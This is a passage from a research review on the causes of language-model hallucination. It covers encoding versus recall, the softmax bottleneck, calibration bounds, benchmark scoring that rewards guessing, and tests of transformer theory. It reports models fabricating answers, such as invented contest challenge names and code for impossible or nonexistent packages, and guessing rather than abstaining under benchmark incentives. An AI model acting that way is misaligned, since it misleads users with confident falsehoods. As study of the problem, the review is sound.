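If storage were the main problem, the facts that models get wrong should be absent from their weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually produces it when prompted with the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They count it as known if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly. Two of these questions reverse the fact, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis).

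GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking (writing intermediate text before answering) they failed to recall 25–33%. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. The grades exclude abstentions, so a failure means that at least half of the graded answers to at least one question were false.

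The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Still, most of these errors can't be due to a lack of space, since the model produces the fact when the prompt resembles the original text.

Tests based on Wikipedia probably overstate how much models know, because developers rely on it heavily for training. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked models about much more obscure facts, such as the research field of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name such a researcher's field and one real piece of their work. The full set of 1,311 questions ranged from well-known to obscure facts, and across 93 openly available models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer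 models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models have improved greatly at reasoning.

This is the best evidence that size limits what models learn. It doesn't show that the models have run out of capacity, because larger models may also need fewer exposures to learn a fact. The two explanations are hard to separate. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites analyses in which limited capacity makes a model more likely to store frequent facts than rare ones, but frequent facts are also the easiest to learn.

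A missing fact also doesn't determine whether a model makes up an answer or declines to give one. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly recognized a Chinese hacking contest that Bojie Li asked about, but made up the names of its challenges. Other models decline so often that, according to Li, refusals can lower their measured accuracy by tens of percentage points. Those models abstain even on facts they have stored, so a missing fact could also lead a model to abstain instead of making up an answer.

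### The softmax bottleneck

A model that has retrieved the right fact still has to output it. It computes the scores for all possible next tokens from a single vector. In GPT-3, this vector has 12,288 numbers, but the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The scores therefore can't all vary independently, and the model can't produce some probability distributions, whatever the rest of the network does. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck, after the function that converts the scores into probabilities.

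For example, each token has an output vector, and its score is the product of that vector with the final vector of the pass. Suppose the output vectors for Paris, Berlin, Lyon and Munich happen to satisfy Paris + Berlin = Lyon + Munich. Then in every distribution the model can produce,

P(Paris) × P(Berlin) = P(Lyon) × P(Munich).

If a user asks for a European capital, the model can't give Paris and Berlin a probability of 1/2 each, because the left side would be 1/4 and the right side 0. It can give all four cities a probability of 1/4, but then half of its answers are false.

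However, the model can also give nearly all the probability to Paris and always be right. To give a true answer, it only has to make one correct token very likely, which is much easier than being able to produce any distribution. Even this can be impossible in extreme cases, such as when vectors have only one number and three tokens have the output vectors −1, 0 and 1. The middle token can then never score higher than both of the others. With more numbers per vector, this problem is easy to avoid, for instance by giving all output vectors the same length and different directions.

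The bottleneck is a real expressive limit that could cause false statements, but there seems to be no direct demonstration that it does so in deployed models. It would be a poor explanation for a wrong birthday, since the digits of the correct date are tokens that models output all the time.

### Sequences that no prompt produces

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, ask a similar question about whole texts. They call a sequence accessible if a model that always picks the most probable next token produces it in response to some prompt. A prompt here can be any list of m vectors, including vectors that don't correspond to real tokens.

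Their main bound comes from counting. Suppose the model can't distinguish numbers that differ by less than ε, and all vectors lie within a distance r of zero. Then there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable prompts, and each leads to only one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^n sequences of length n. Some of these must be inaccessible once

n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V,

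and beyond that length the accessible share shrinks exponentially. If one prompt vector carries 10,000 bits and one output token 16, for example, a single vector can't reach every sequence longer than 625 tokens.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of several models with up to 3 billion parameters and searched for one to five prompt vectors that would make a model output a given passage exactly. The success rate was high up to a certain passage length and then dropped sharply. This length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Passages from books could be longer than random strings, probably because the model can predict part of a natural text without help from the prompt vectors. The theoretical increase in length per vector was 4.6 to 20.4 times the measured one, depending on the model and the version of the bound. The abstract gives a factor of less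 than 10, but for two of the seven models compared, every version of the bound gave a factor above 10.

Under a stronger assumption about precision, they prove that a transformer has only finitely many possible outputs, even if prompts can be arbitrarily long. They connect this result to failures at copying. They fine-tuned models to repeat random strings of up to 50 tokens, and the models stayed near 100% accuracy on short strings but failed abruptly above a length that varied by model.

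The pattern fits the theory, but the theorem doesn't predict where it occurs. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, the theorem guarantees inaccessible sequences only at lengths above 10^400 tokens, even if ε is as large as r. The true limit could be much lower, and Meyer and colleagues leave testing this bound empirically to future work. Until then, a simpler explanation is that the models were trained only on short strings.

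A failed copy counts as a hallucination if the model presents it as exact, and for a long enough string there may be no prompt that makes the model output the true answer. But most factual answers are only a few tokens long. You can confirm that a model is able to output Kalai's correct birthday by asking it to repeat the date. If it gives a wrong date when asked for his birthday, the question failed to elicit a date that another prompt can produce.

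Models can fail to produce an answer they rank above the alternatives. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model scored the correct answer highest among the options it was given but didn't generate it in extensive sampling. More capacity or a larger output vector wouldn't obviously help with this failure.

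## Explanations from training data and scoring

The theorems about bandwidth, depth and storage start from a limit on what a model can do, while other explanations start from its training data and how developers score it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of hallucination that has "nothing to do with the transformer LM architecture". This minimum would apply even to a model with unlimited memory and computing power, trained on error-free text.

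### Facts without a pattern

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Knowing other people's birthdays, for example, doesn't tell you when Kalai was born. By contrast, "572 < 120523" follows from a rule, so a model can get it right without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get facts of this second kind wrong.

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact from a source is one that the training data doesn't contain. Nobody can observe this directly, but a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates it as

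(number of facts that appear exactly once) / (total number of facts in the data, counting repeats).

A fact that appears only once in a sample could easily have been missed, so the number of such facts indicates how many others the sample did miss. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, with 80 for each of ten celebrities and one for each of 200 other people. The estimated missing mass is 200/1,000, or 20%, although 95% of the people in the data appear only once. This means there is roughly a one in five chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone new.

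Calibration is easiest to explain with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to facts. Take all the statements that a model produces with some probability z. The model is calibrated if, for every z, those statements also have an average probability of z in real text. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that separates the model from this ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Checking the probabilities of single words would miss the point. Trigram models are calibrated in that sense, but they mostly produce gibberish, which nobody would believe.)

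About 20% of the birthday statements in real text are about people who aren't in the training data, so a calibrated model has to mention such people at about the same rate. It has no information about their birthdays, so it gets 364 out of 365 of these statements wrong on average. The model could avoid every error by mentioning only the 210 people in the data, but they would then account for 100% of its birthday statements instead of 80%, a miscalibration of 0.2.

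Kalai and Vempala turn this into a bound. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / plausible falsehoods) − 6.2/√n,

where n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This isn't quite right for birthdays, since knowing one date for a person rules out the others, but a weaker version of the bound allows for some unevenness.

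For birthdays without a year, there are 364 false dates for every true one. The third term is then 0.82, and the bound does not guarantee any minimum rate of hallucination. If the statements include a year of birth within a given century, there are about 36,500 false dates per person and the term falls to 0.008. A calibrated model trained on a billion documents then hallucinates at least 19% of the time.

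This argument concerns errors about people who never appear in the data. The number of people who appear exactly once is used only to estimate how many others are missing. A model with enough storage capacity could memorize all the people who appear once. A real model probably forgets many of them, which is an additional source of error.

The argument also doesn't cover invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' websites and in several indexes. Few titles appear only once, so there is little statistical reason for a model to make titles up. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

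### Is calibration to blame?

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that isn't in its training data. When the training data are all true, a model can't hallucinate without innovating, and they prove that the converse almost holds. If there are at least 364 unseen falsehoods for every fact, a model that innovates at all hallucinates with a probability of at least 99.7%. If its innovation rate is 20%, its hallucination rate is at least 19.5% with a probability of at least 90%.

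The model can either spread its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably false too. Calibration matters only because a calibrated model has to assign some probability to unseen statements whenever some facts are missing from the training data.

This result is cleaner than Kalai and Vempala's, but its assumptions already include much of the conclusion. Das and Srivastava also assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so the model can't learn anything that helps it identify the true ones. A correct sum that appears in no training document would count as innovation, but a model that has learned to add gets it right. The result therefore applies to arbitrary facts, such as someone's birthday or what they had for lunch, but not to statements a model can work out by reasoning.

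Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't show how far the result extends. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But the judges, who were the researchers and four language models, only decided whether a text could be a review, which tests for nonsense more than for falsehood. They acknowledge that the relationship may not hold in modern language models.

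(Another theory that ignores architecture studies a learner that sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct, for every error rate above zero, a collection of languages for which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one. These collections are uncountably large, though, and the languages that computer programs can recognize form a countable collection, for which a learner can stop making errors after finitely many steps.)

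### Using a language model as a classifier

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that receive prompts and may abstain. They reduce the problem of recognizing valid text to the problem of generating it, which shows that generating is at least as hard:

1. For each prompt, sort the plausible responses into valid ones, V, and errors, E.
2. Make a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are random errors.
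3. Use the language model as a classifier, which accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.

Write m for the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong. Then

error rate of the model ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the accepted responses and their total probability in the training text.

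The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a false response, the model produces that response with probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier rejects a true response, the model has given that response too little probability. A calibrated model must then have put the missing probability on other rejected responses, few of which are valid.

Suppose a prompt asks for one person's birthday. It has two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 false dates. Suppose also that the training text always gives the date.

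| Model | m | δ | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each of the 365 dates the same probability | 1/2 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the true date | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always abstains | 1/2 | 1 | None | 0% |

The abstaining model is no better than the first one at recognizing the true date. It makes no errors because it is as miscalibrated as possible.

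Standard pretraining pushes models away from that solution. It minimizes cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted responses up or down would reduce this penalty. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. Consistent with this, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

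For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the reduction gives lower and upper bounds on the error rate. If 20% of a billion training examples are questions that appear with an answer exactly once, then with 99% probability any model has an error rate of at least 18.9% − δ on birthdays. One calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.0%. It memorizes every answer it sees, guesses at random when it hasn't seen the answer, and abstains at exactly the rate found in the training text. People rarely write that they don't know somebody's birthday, so a model that imitates their text rarely abstains.

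### Where expressive power comes in

Kalai and colleagues list several reasons why m might be large. Lack of expressive power is half of one of them, "poor models", which also covers models that merely fit badly. The following quantity isolates the expressive part:

opt = the lowest m that any setting of the weights achieves, with any threshold.

Since no model in the family can have a smaller m than this,

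error rate ≥ 2 × opt − |V|/|E| − δ.

If the sizes of V and E vary between prompts, the bound uses the largest V and the smallest E. For example, suppose the best setting of the weights gets 10% of the test items wrong, and each question has two valid responses and 1,000 false ones. Then every calibrated model in the family has an error rate of at least 19.8%.

The trigram model from the beginning, which can't tell "She lost it" from "He lost it", has the largest possible opt. The test contains four equally common pairs of prompt and ending, two valid and two not. The model gives "her mind" the same probability after either prompt, so the classifier must accept both pairs or reject both, and one of them is wrong. The same goes for "his mind", so opt is 1/2. For questions with C options, exactly one of them correct, a separate theorem replaces the bound by

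error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt,

which is 1/2 for the trigram model. This version doesn't need calibration, but it rules out abstention. If we add "I don't know" as a valid response and return to the general bound, |V|/|E| is 2 and the guarantee disappears.

The general bound connects premise 1 (that some questions need a function the model can't compute) to premise 3 (that the model errs), which the expressive limits alone don't do, but it has two conditions. The model must be calibrated, which comes from the training objective. Opt must also be large, meaning every setting of the weights fails often on the test, not just on one prompt in a billion. Most known limits for transformers concern the worst case. Peng and colleagues prove an average error rate, but only for a single layer with very long prompts.

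Kalai and colleagues use letter counting as their example from real models. In their tests, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, like DeepSeek-V3, miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, giving answers as high as 7. They mention unfamiliar prompts as another possible cause but think poor models matter more, because DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly. The prompt told the models to give the number "with no commentary", so they could not spell out the word in the answer.

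None of this shows that opt is large for letter counting. To count the Ds in a word of four tokens, a model could look up the count for each token in a table with one row per token, then add the four numbers. Some setting of DeepSeek-V3's weights could very likely do that. The failure looks more like a bad fit than a limit on expressive power, though nobody seems to have calculated opt for a model of this size.

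The other factors in the paper have little to do with expressive power.

| Factor | Example | Would a more expressive model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts | A birthday that isn't in the data | No, because the information is missing |
| Poor model, family too weak | Trigram model | Yes |
| Poor model, badly fitted | Probably letter counting | No, it needs better training |
| Computational hardness | Decrypting a message without the key | No, see below |
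| Unfamiliar prompts | "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" | Not by itself |
| Errors in the training data | Common misconceptions | No |

The encryption example of computational hardness shows a problem of learnability rather than a limit on expressive power. Kalai and colleagues assume a secret key that stays the same for all messages. If no efficient method can tell a correct decryption from a random message, a calibrated model that answers such prompts will almost always be wrong. Some setting of a large model's weights could contain the key and the decryption procedure, but training has no feasible way to find that setting.

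### Scoring that rewards guessing

These bounds apply to a model that has only been pretrained. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce hallucination, which can make the model less calibrated, so that the lower bound no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues therefore give a separate explanation for why models still hallucinate after this training, which is the way benchmarks score answers.

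Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure a model is. A guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. There, "I don't know" might score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer with some hallucinations (5 or 6).

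They propose to tell the model in the prompt that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence q then expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few extra hallucination tests won't change much if the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

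The mathematics here is trivial, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues say themselves. Their claim that these scores influence how developers train their models needs evidence. It is plausible, since companies advertise their benchmark results, but the paper supports it with a survey of benchmarks, not with an experiment that trains the same model under different scoring rules. In a post about the paper, OpenAI also says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations and describes the problem as one of incentives. The title of the 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, puts this part of the argument first.

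### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

The best evidence that guessing is optional comes from two OpenAI models. Kalai and colleagues compare the results of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists as o4-mini's successor, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a ChatGPT classifier grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last two rows of the table show scores calculated from the published rates under different scoring rules.

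| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions, no deduction | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off per wrong answer | −51 | −4 |

The newer model gave almost as many correct answers as the older one and about a third as many wrong ones, but an accuracy leaderboard would rank it lower. It didn't abstain at random, since declining half of the questions without regard to what it knew would have cut its accuracy to about 12%. Even so, if each wrong answer loses a point, both models score below one that always says "I don't know".

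The evidence for 2026 models is weaker. The website Live in the Future reports results from AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, for three models that newer ones have since replaced. It reports that all three were about 57% accurate, with "hallucination rates" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The hallucination rate of 86% is presumably the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right, since it can't be a share of all questions if accuracy is 57%. On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, Gemini 22% and Claude 15%. The website's figure of 1.51 false answers per correct one comes from dividing 86 by 57 and is too high by a factor of more than two. Two of the three accuracy figures are only approximate, so one can conclude at most that models with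 similar accuracy seem to differ a lot in how often they guess.

### What this means for premise 3

The error rate on the same benchmark can fall from 75% to 26% with little change in accuracy, so most of o4-mini's errors were avoidable. It could write "I don't know", since it did so on 1% of the questions. Premise 3 therefore seems to depend heavily on training.

This comparison isn't controlled, because the two models may differ in size and architecture as well as in training, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's size. The newer model may have extra expressive power that helps it recognize the limits of its knowledge, though the nearly equal accuracy gives no sign of a large difference in what the two models can recall. Recognizing those limits also may not require much expressive power. In an example from OpenAI's post, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline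 a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to work out how confident it is. Yang and Jia's experiments on retraction come closer to a controlled test, because further training made the same network retract more of its false answers.

A defender of the expressive explanation can fairly reply that SimpleQA tests recall, and that limits on computation were not meant to explain errors of recall. The two explanations are compatible because the statistical bounds apply to facts without a pattern, while the limits on depth and bandwidth apply to questions that have a pattern but take too much computation. Kalai and Vempala themselves accept that a transformer may begin a sentence that computational limits prevent it from completing truthfully, and they expect that better architectures could reduce errors on systematic facts.

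Even on those questions, the model can abstain, and a scoring rule that gives no credit for abstaining rewards a guess about a network of flights as much as a guess about a birthday. Models might still be worse at detecting that a computation exceeds their abilities than at detecting that they haven't learned a name. SimpleQA can't test this because none of its questions require a long computation.

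## Whether expressive limits predict the errors models make

Premise 4 is that the hallucinations people encounter in practice come largely from questions that require a function the model can't compute. If so, models should fail on tasks that are hard according to theory and rarely make errors on tasks within their expressive power.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked whether models fail where theory says they should. They took seven theories of what a transformer can do in one forward pass and worked out whether each theory makes a task easy or hard, proving new results where the literature had none. The 19 tasks include taking the majority of a string of bits, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding a path through a network. Altabaa and colleagues then ran three kinds of experiment:

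- Same length: they trained small transformers with four layers on 256 to 65,536 examples and tested them on new inputs of the same size, from 8 to 256. This shows how much data a task needs as it grows.
- Longer inputs: they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, with 27 combinations of model size and method of encoding positions.
- Language models: they gave the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off and sizes up to 128.

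A task counted as easy if a single model reached 90% accuracy at the largest size, on a scale where always giving the same answer, even the best one, usually scores 0%. For longer inputs, the same model also had to pass at every smaller size. The table shows how often each theory was right.

| Theory | How it describes a transformer | Tasks it calls easy | Right, same length | Right, longer inputs | Right, language models |
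|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks exactly one earlier token | 8 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | A circuit of constant depth without threshold gates | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | The same with threshold gates | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | A program that moves information only by counting earlier tokens | 7 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
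| MPC | Machines with small memories that exchange messages in a few rounds | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | A few bits and tokens cross any cut in the prompt | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if changing one input bit often changes the answer | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| For comparison: always predict failure | | None | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

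No theory fits throughout. C-RASP comes closest, but for language models even C-RASP does worse than a rule that predicts failure every time. (Schnabel and Tomlinson helped to devise BAPO, so it is to their credit that they report its middling score.)

Predictions that a task would be "hard" came true much more often than predictions that it would be "easy". Summing the cells of the matrix for the same-length experiment gives 34 correct out of 40 "hard" predictions and 47 out of 83 "easy" ones. For language models, the counts are 38 of 40 and 11 of 69. The language model result is weak evidence for expressive limits, because the models failed on 15 of the 17 tasks and nearly any prediction of failure would have come true. TC0 and AC0 are upper bounds, so an "easy" prediction from them means only that the theorem doesn't rule the task out, and a model's failure doesn't contradict it. Other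 "easy" predictions rest on weights that a theorist built by hand, which training may never find.

### Right predictions for the wrong reason

A task can also be hard for a reason other than the one the theory gives. The clearest case is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The star-free, AC0 and C-RASP bounds all imply that transformers can't express it, and the small models failed on it, as predicted.

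The transformers failed to learn whether the number of ones is odd even on strings of eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, and in the runs with the most data, each appeared about 2,000 times in training. Accuracy on the training examples was still between 49.7% and 59.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Some setting of the weights gets all 256 right, because an attention head can average the bits to find how many are ones, and the next step only has to look up which of the nine possible counts are odd. Altabaa and colleagues therefore suspect that the main barrier is optimization. They suspect that the true cause is closest to the sensitivity theory, which holds that a function that changes with every flipped bit has solutions that are isolated and hard for training to reach.

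Several other correct predictions have the same weakness:

- Looking up a token by its content: in the simplest version, a model finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and returns whatever followed it. C-RASP calls this hard because it has no way to look tokens up by content. Small transformers learned it anyway, and 5 of the 27 configurations still managed it at eight times the longest training length. C-RASP also predicts failure when the model has to repeat the lookup two or three times, and there it is right, but its reason can't be the correct one.
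- Finding an edge: the model has to say whether a list of connections contains a given one. Star-free and C-RASP correctly predict failure. The task became learnable when the prompt put the question first and training labeled every connection in the list, not just the final answer.
- Finding a path: every theory that covers this task predicts failure for large networks. The small models already failed on networks with eight points, which is a size the theorems don't address.

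The language models failed at taking a majority and at returning the symbol in a given position once the strings got long, although small transformers learned both tasks. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to the largest size.

These experiments measure task failure, which is different from hallucination. The prompts required an answer in a fixed format with no option to abstain, and Altabaa and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. The results can therefore show which functions models get wrong when they have to answer, but not whether a model would have made the false claim on its own. People also rarely ask chatbots to do tasks like computing the parity of 128 bits.

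### Errors on a function the model can express

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies a task on which limited expressive power can't explain a model's errors. The input is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" must return the bit from the most recent "write". After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can perform this task, and a single attention head is enough for the lookup.

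Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The models seemed to make no errors on new sequences of this kind. They were then tested on sequences with unusual proportions of "ignore" instructions, 98% and 10%. The models made errors on both, at rates that varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory, made no errors in all 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training data.

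Part of the problem is that attention gives some weight to every token. Suppose the correct token's unscaled weight is 148 times that of any other token. With 100 other tokens, it gets 60% of the total weight, and with 1,000 it gets 13%. Larger weights can compensate at any fixed length, so this is an expressive limit only if the prompt can grow without bound. This spreading of weight also doesn't explain errors on the dense sequences, where the relevant "write" is usually close by. When Liu and colleagues pushed the models to concentrate their attention, errors fell by a factor of about ten, but some models then concentrated it on the wrong "write".

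They trained 10,625 transformers with different settings. Including the unusual sequences in the training data helped by far the most, and 6 of 25 runs trained this way made no detectable error. Bigger models and more of the ordinary data helped much less.

A wrong "read" is a simple case of a model contradicting its prompt. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that such glitches account for a non-negligible part of the reasoning errors of real language models, but they say that confirming this is far beyond the scope of their paper. They found rare errors of the same kind in language models with around 10 billion parameters, and these errors became more frequent as the sequences got longer.

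The comparison with the LSTM shows that an architecture can cause errors without having an expressive limit. Both networks can represent the solution, but after training, the LSTM's version works everywhere while the transformer's only mostly works. The transformer architecture might therefore be partly to blame for hallucination, even though it can compute the answer.

### False answers when the model holds the true one

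For factual questions, the corresponding test is whether a model that gives a false answer has the true one stored. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives to the answer, or internal. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to judge from the model's internal vectors whether an answer is correct.

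The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal score ranked answers better than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. Its average relative improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

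One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second and every wrong answer below them. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never generated it.

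This shows that the information is in the weights, but it doesn't quite show that one pass could have produced the answer. The probe reads the model's vectors after the model has processed the correct answer as input, and recognizing an answer may take less computation than finding it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites studies that help fill this gap. In them, researchers changed a model's internal vectors during the pass, without changing its weights, and the model produced the correct answer.

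Hidden knowledge also explains only a minority of these models' errors. When the models took the most probable token at each step, they answered 21% of questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the best internal score raised this to 24%, and adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32%. In the other 68% of cases, the probe didn't pick the correct answer even though it was among the candidates. Many of those facts may be missing from models of this size.

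Calderon and colleagues found a similar dependence on size with their facts from Wikipedia. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode 23%. Limited storage could therefore matter a lot for small models, though they may also just learn more slowly. GPT-5.2, by contrast, had encoded more than 70% of the facts it couldn't produce even with thinking. That figure is about the nearest thing to a frequency count for premise 4, and it is evidence against the premise, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

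Calderon and colleagues also compared open questions with multiple choice. On open questions, GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed the order. In multiple choice, none of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions, and 9 did better. The models had evidently encoded the connection in both directions but couldn't always recall it.

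### Frequent associations that outweigh the true one

The Volvo example suggests why a model might produce a false answer while holding the true one, since "B58" probably appears far more often near "BMW". In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) build a general account from this idea. Their example describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the language model Olmo-7B tends to continue with Elton John, who is English. Adding "He never watched the Lion King" makes Elton John more likely still, despite the word "never", presumably because he wrote songs for the film.

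Sun and colleagues measure how strongly some words s in a prompt, which needn't be adjacent, favor an output o:

association(o, s) = log [ P(o, given that the prompt contains s) / P(o) ].

If the groups of words act independently, the log-probability of an output is its general log-probability plus the sum of its associations with each group in the prompt. Suppose Elton John and Elvis Crespo are equally common overall, "Lion King" makes Elton John 20 times as likely, and "born in New York" makes Elvis Crespo 5 times as likely. Elton John, the false answer, is then four times as likely as Elvis Crespo, the true one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* says in its conference abstract that LLMs hallucinate because "more frequent but non-factual associations outweigh faithful ones".

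One method for finding the words responsible for a given error puts parts of the prompt into many randomly varied texts and measures how often the same false output recurs. The words it found reproduced the error more reliably than those found by standard attribution methods, and their associations with the false outputs also appeared in Olmo's training data.

This account explains Fu and colleagues' example of the New York politicians much better than limited expressive power does. Hillary Clinton was a senator for New York, and Michael Bloomberg was mayor of New York City. Both names are strongly associated with "politician" and "New York", and less strongly, if at all, with being born there.

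Expressive power plays some part in Sun and colleagues' account of hallucination. They argue that models have to rely on parts of a prompt because they can't memorize every sequence. Olmo-7B, for example, trained on about 3 trillion tokens, or over 400 per parameter. But limited storage doesn't determine which parts a model relies on, and "born in New York" is no longer than "Lion King". Sun and colleagues also prove that a transformer with l layers can represent combinations of fewer than 2^l tokens, so five layers are enough for 31 tokens.

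A weakness of the framework is that it can accommodate almost anything. Sun and colleagues say they offer an intuitive perspective and have not rigorously proved that the framework unifies the known causes. They redescribe causes such as rare facts, random sampling, false training data and even architectural limits as strong or weak associations. The framework is most informative when the training data confirm that a specific false association is strong.

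### Asking for the impossible

The tasks discussed so far have had correct answers. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested premise 3 (that the model errs where it could have abstained) very directly by asking 17 openly available models for code that can't exist. Some of the 270 impossible requests were impossible in theory, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in a stream with a constant amount of memory. Others named something plausible that doesn't exist, such as the JavaScript package `express-fastrouter`. Another 91 requests were similar but could be met.

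Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. Models fabricated an answer to 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In most of the remaining cases they did something sensible, such as correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 requests that could be met.

| Share of requests with a fabricated answer | Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 14–32 billion (8 models) | 80 billion or more (5 models) |
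|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent | 88% | 71% | 61% |
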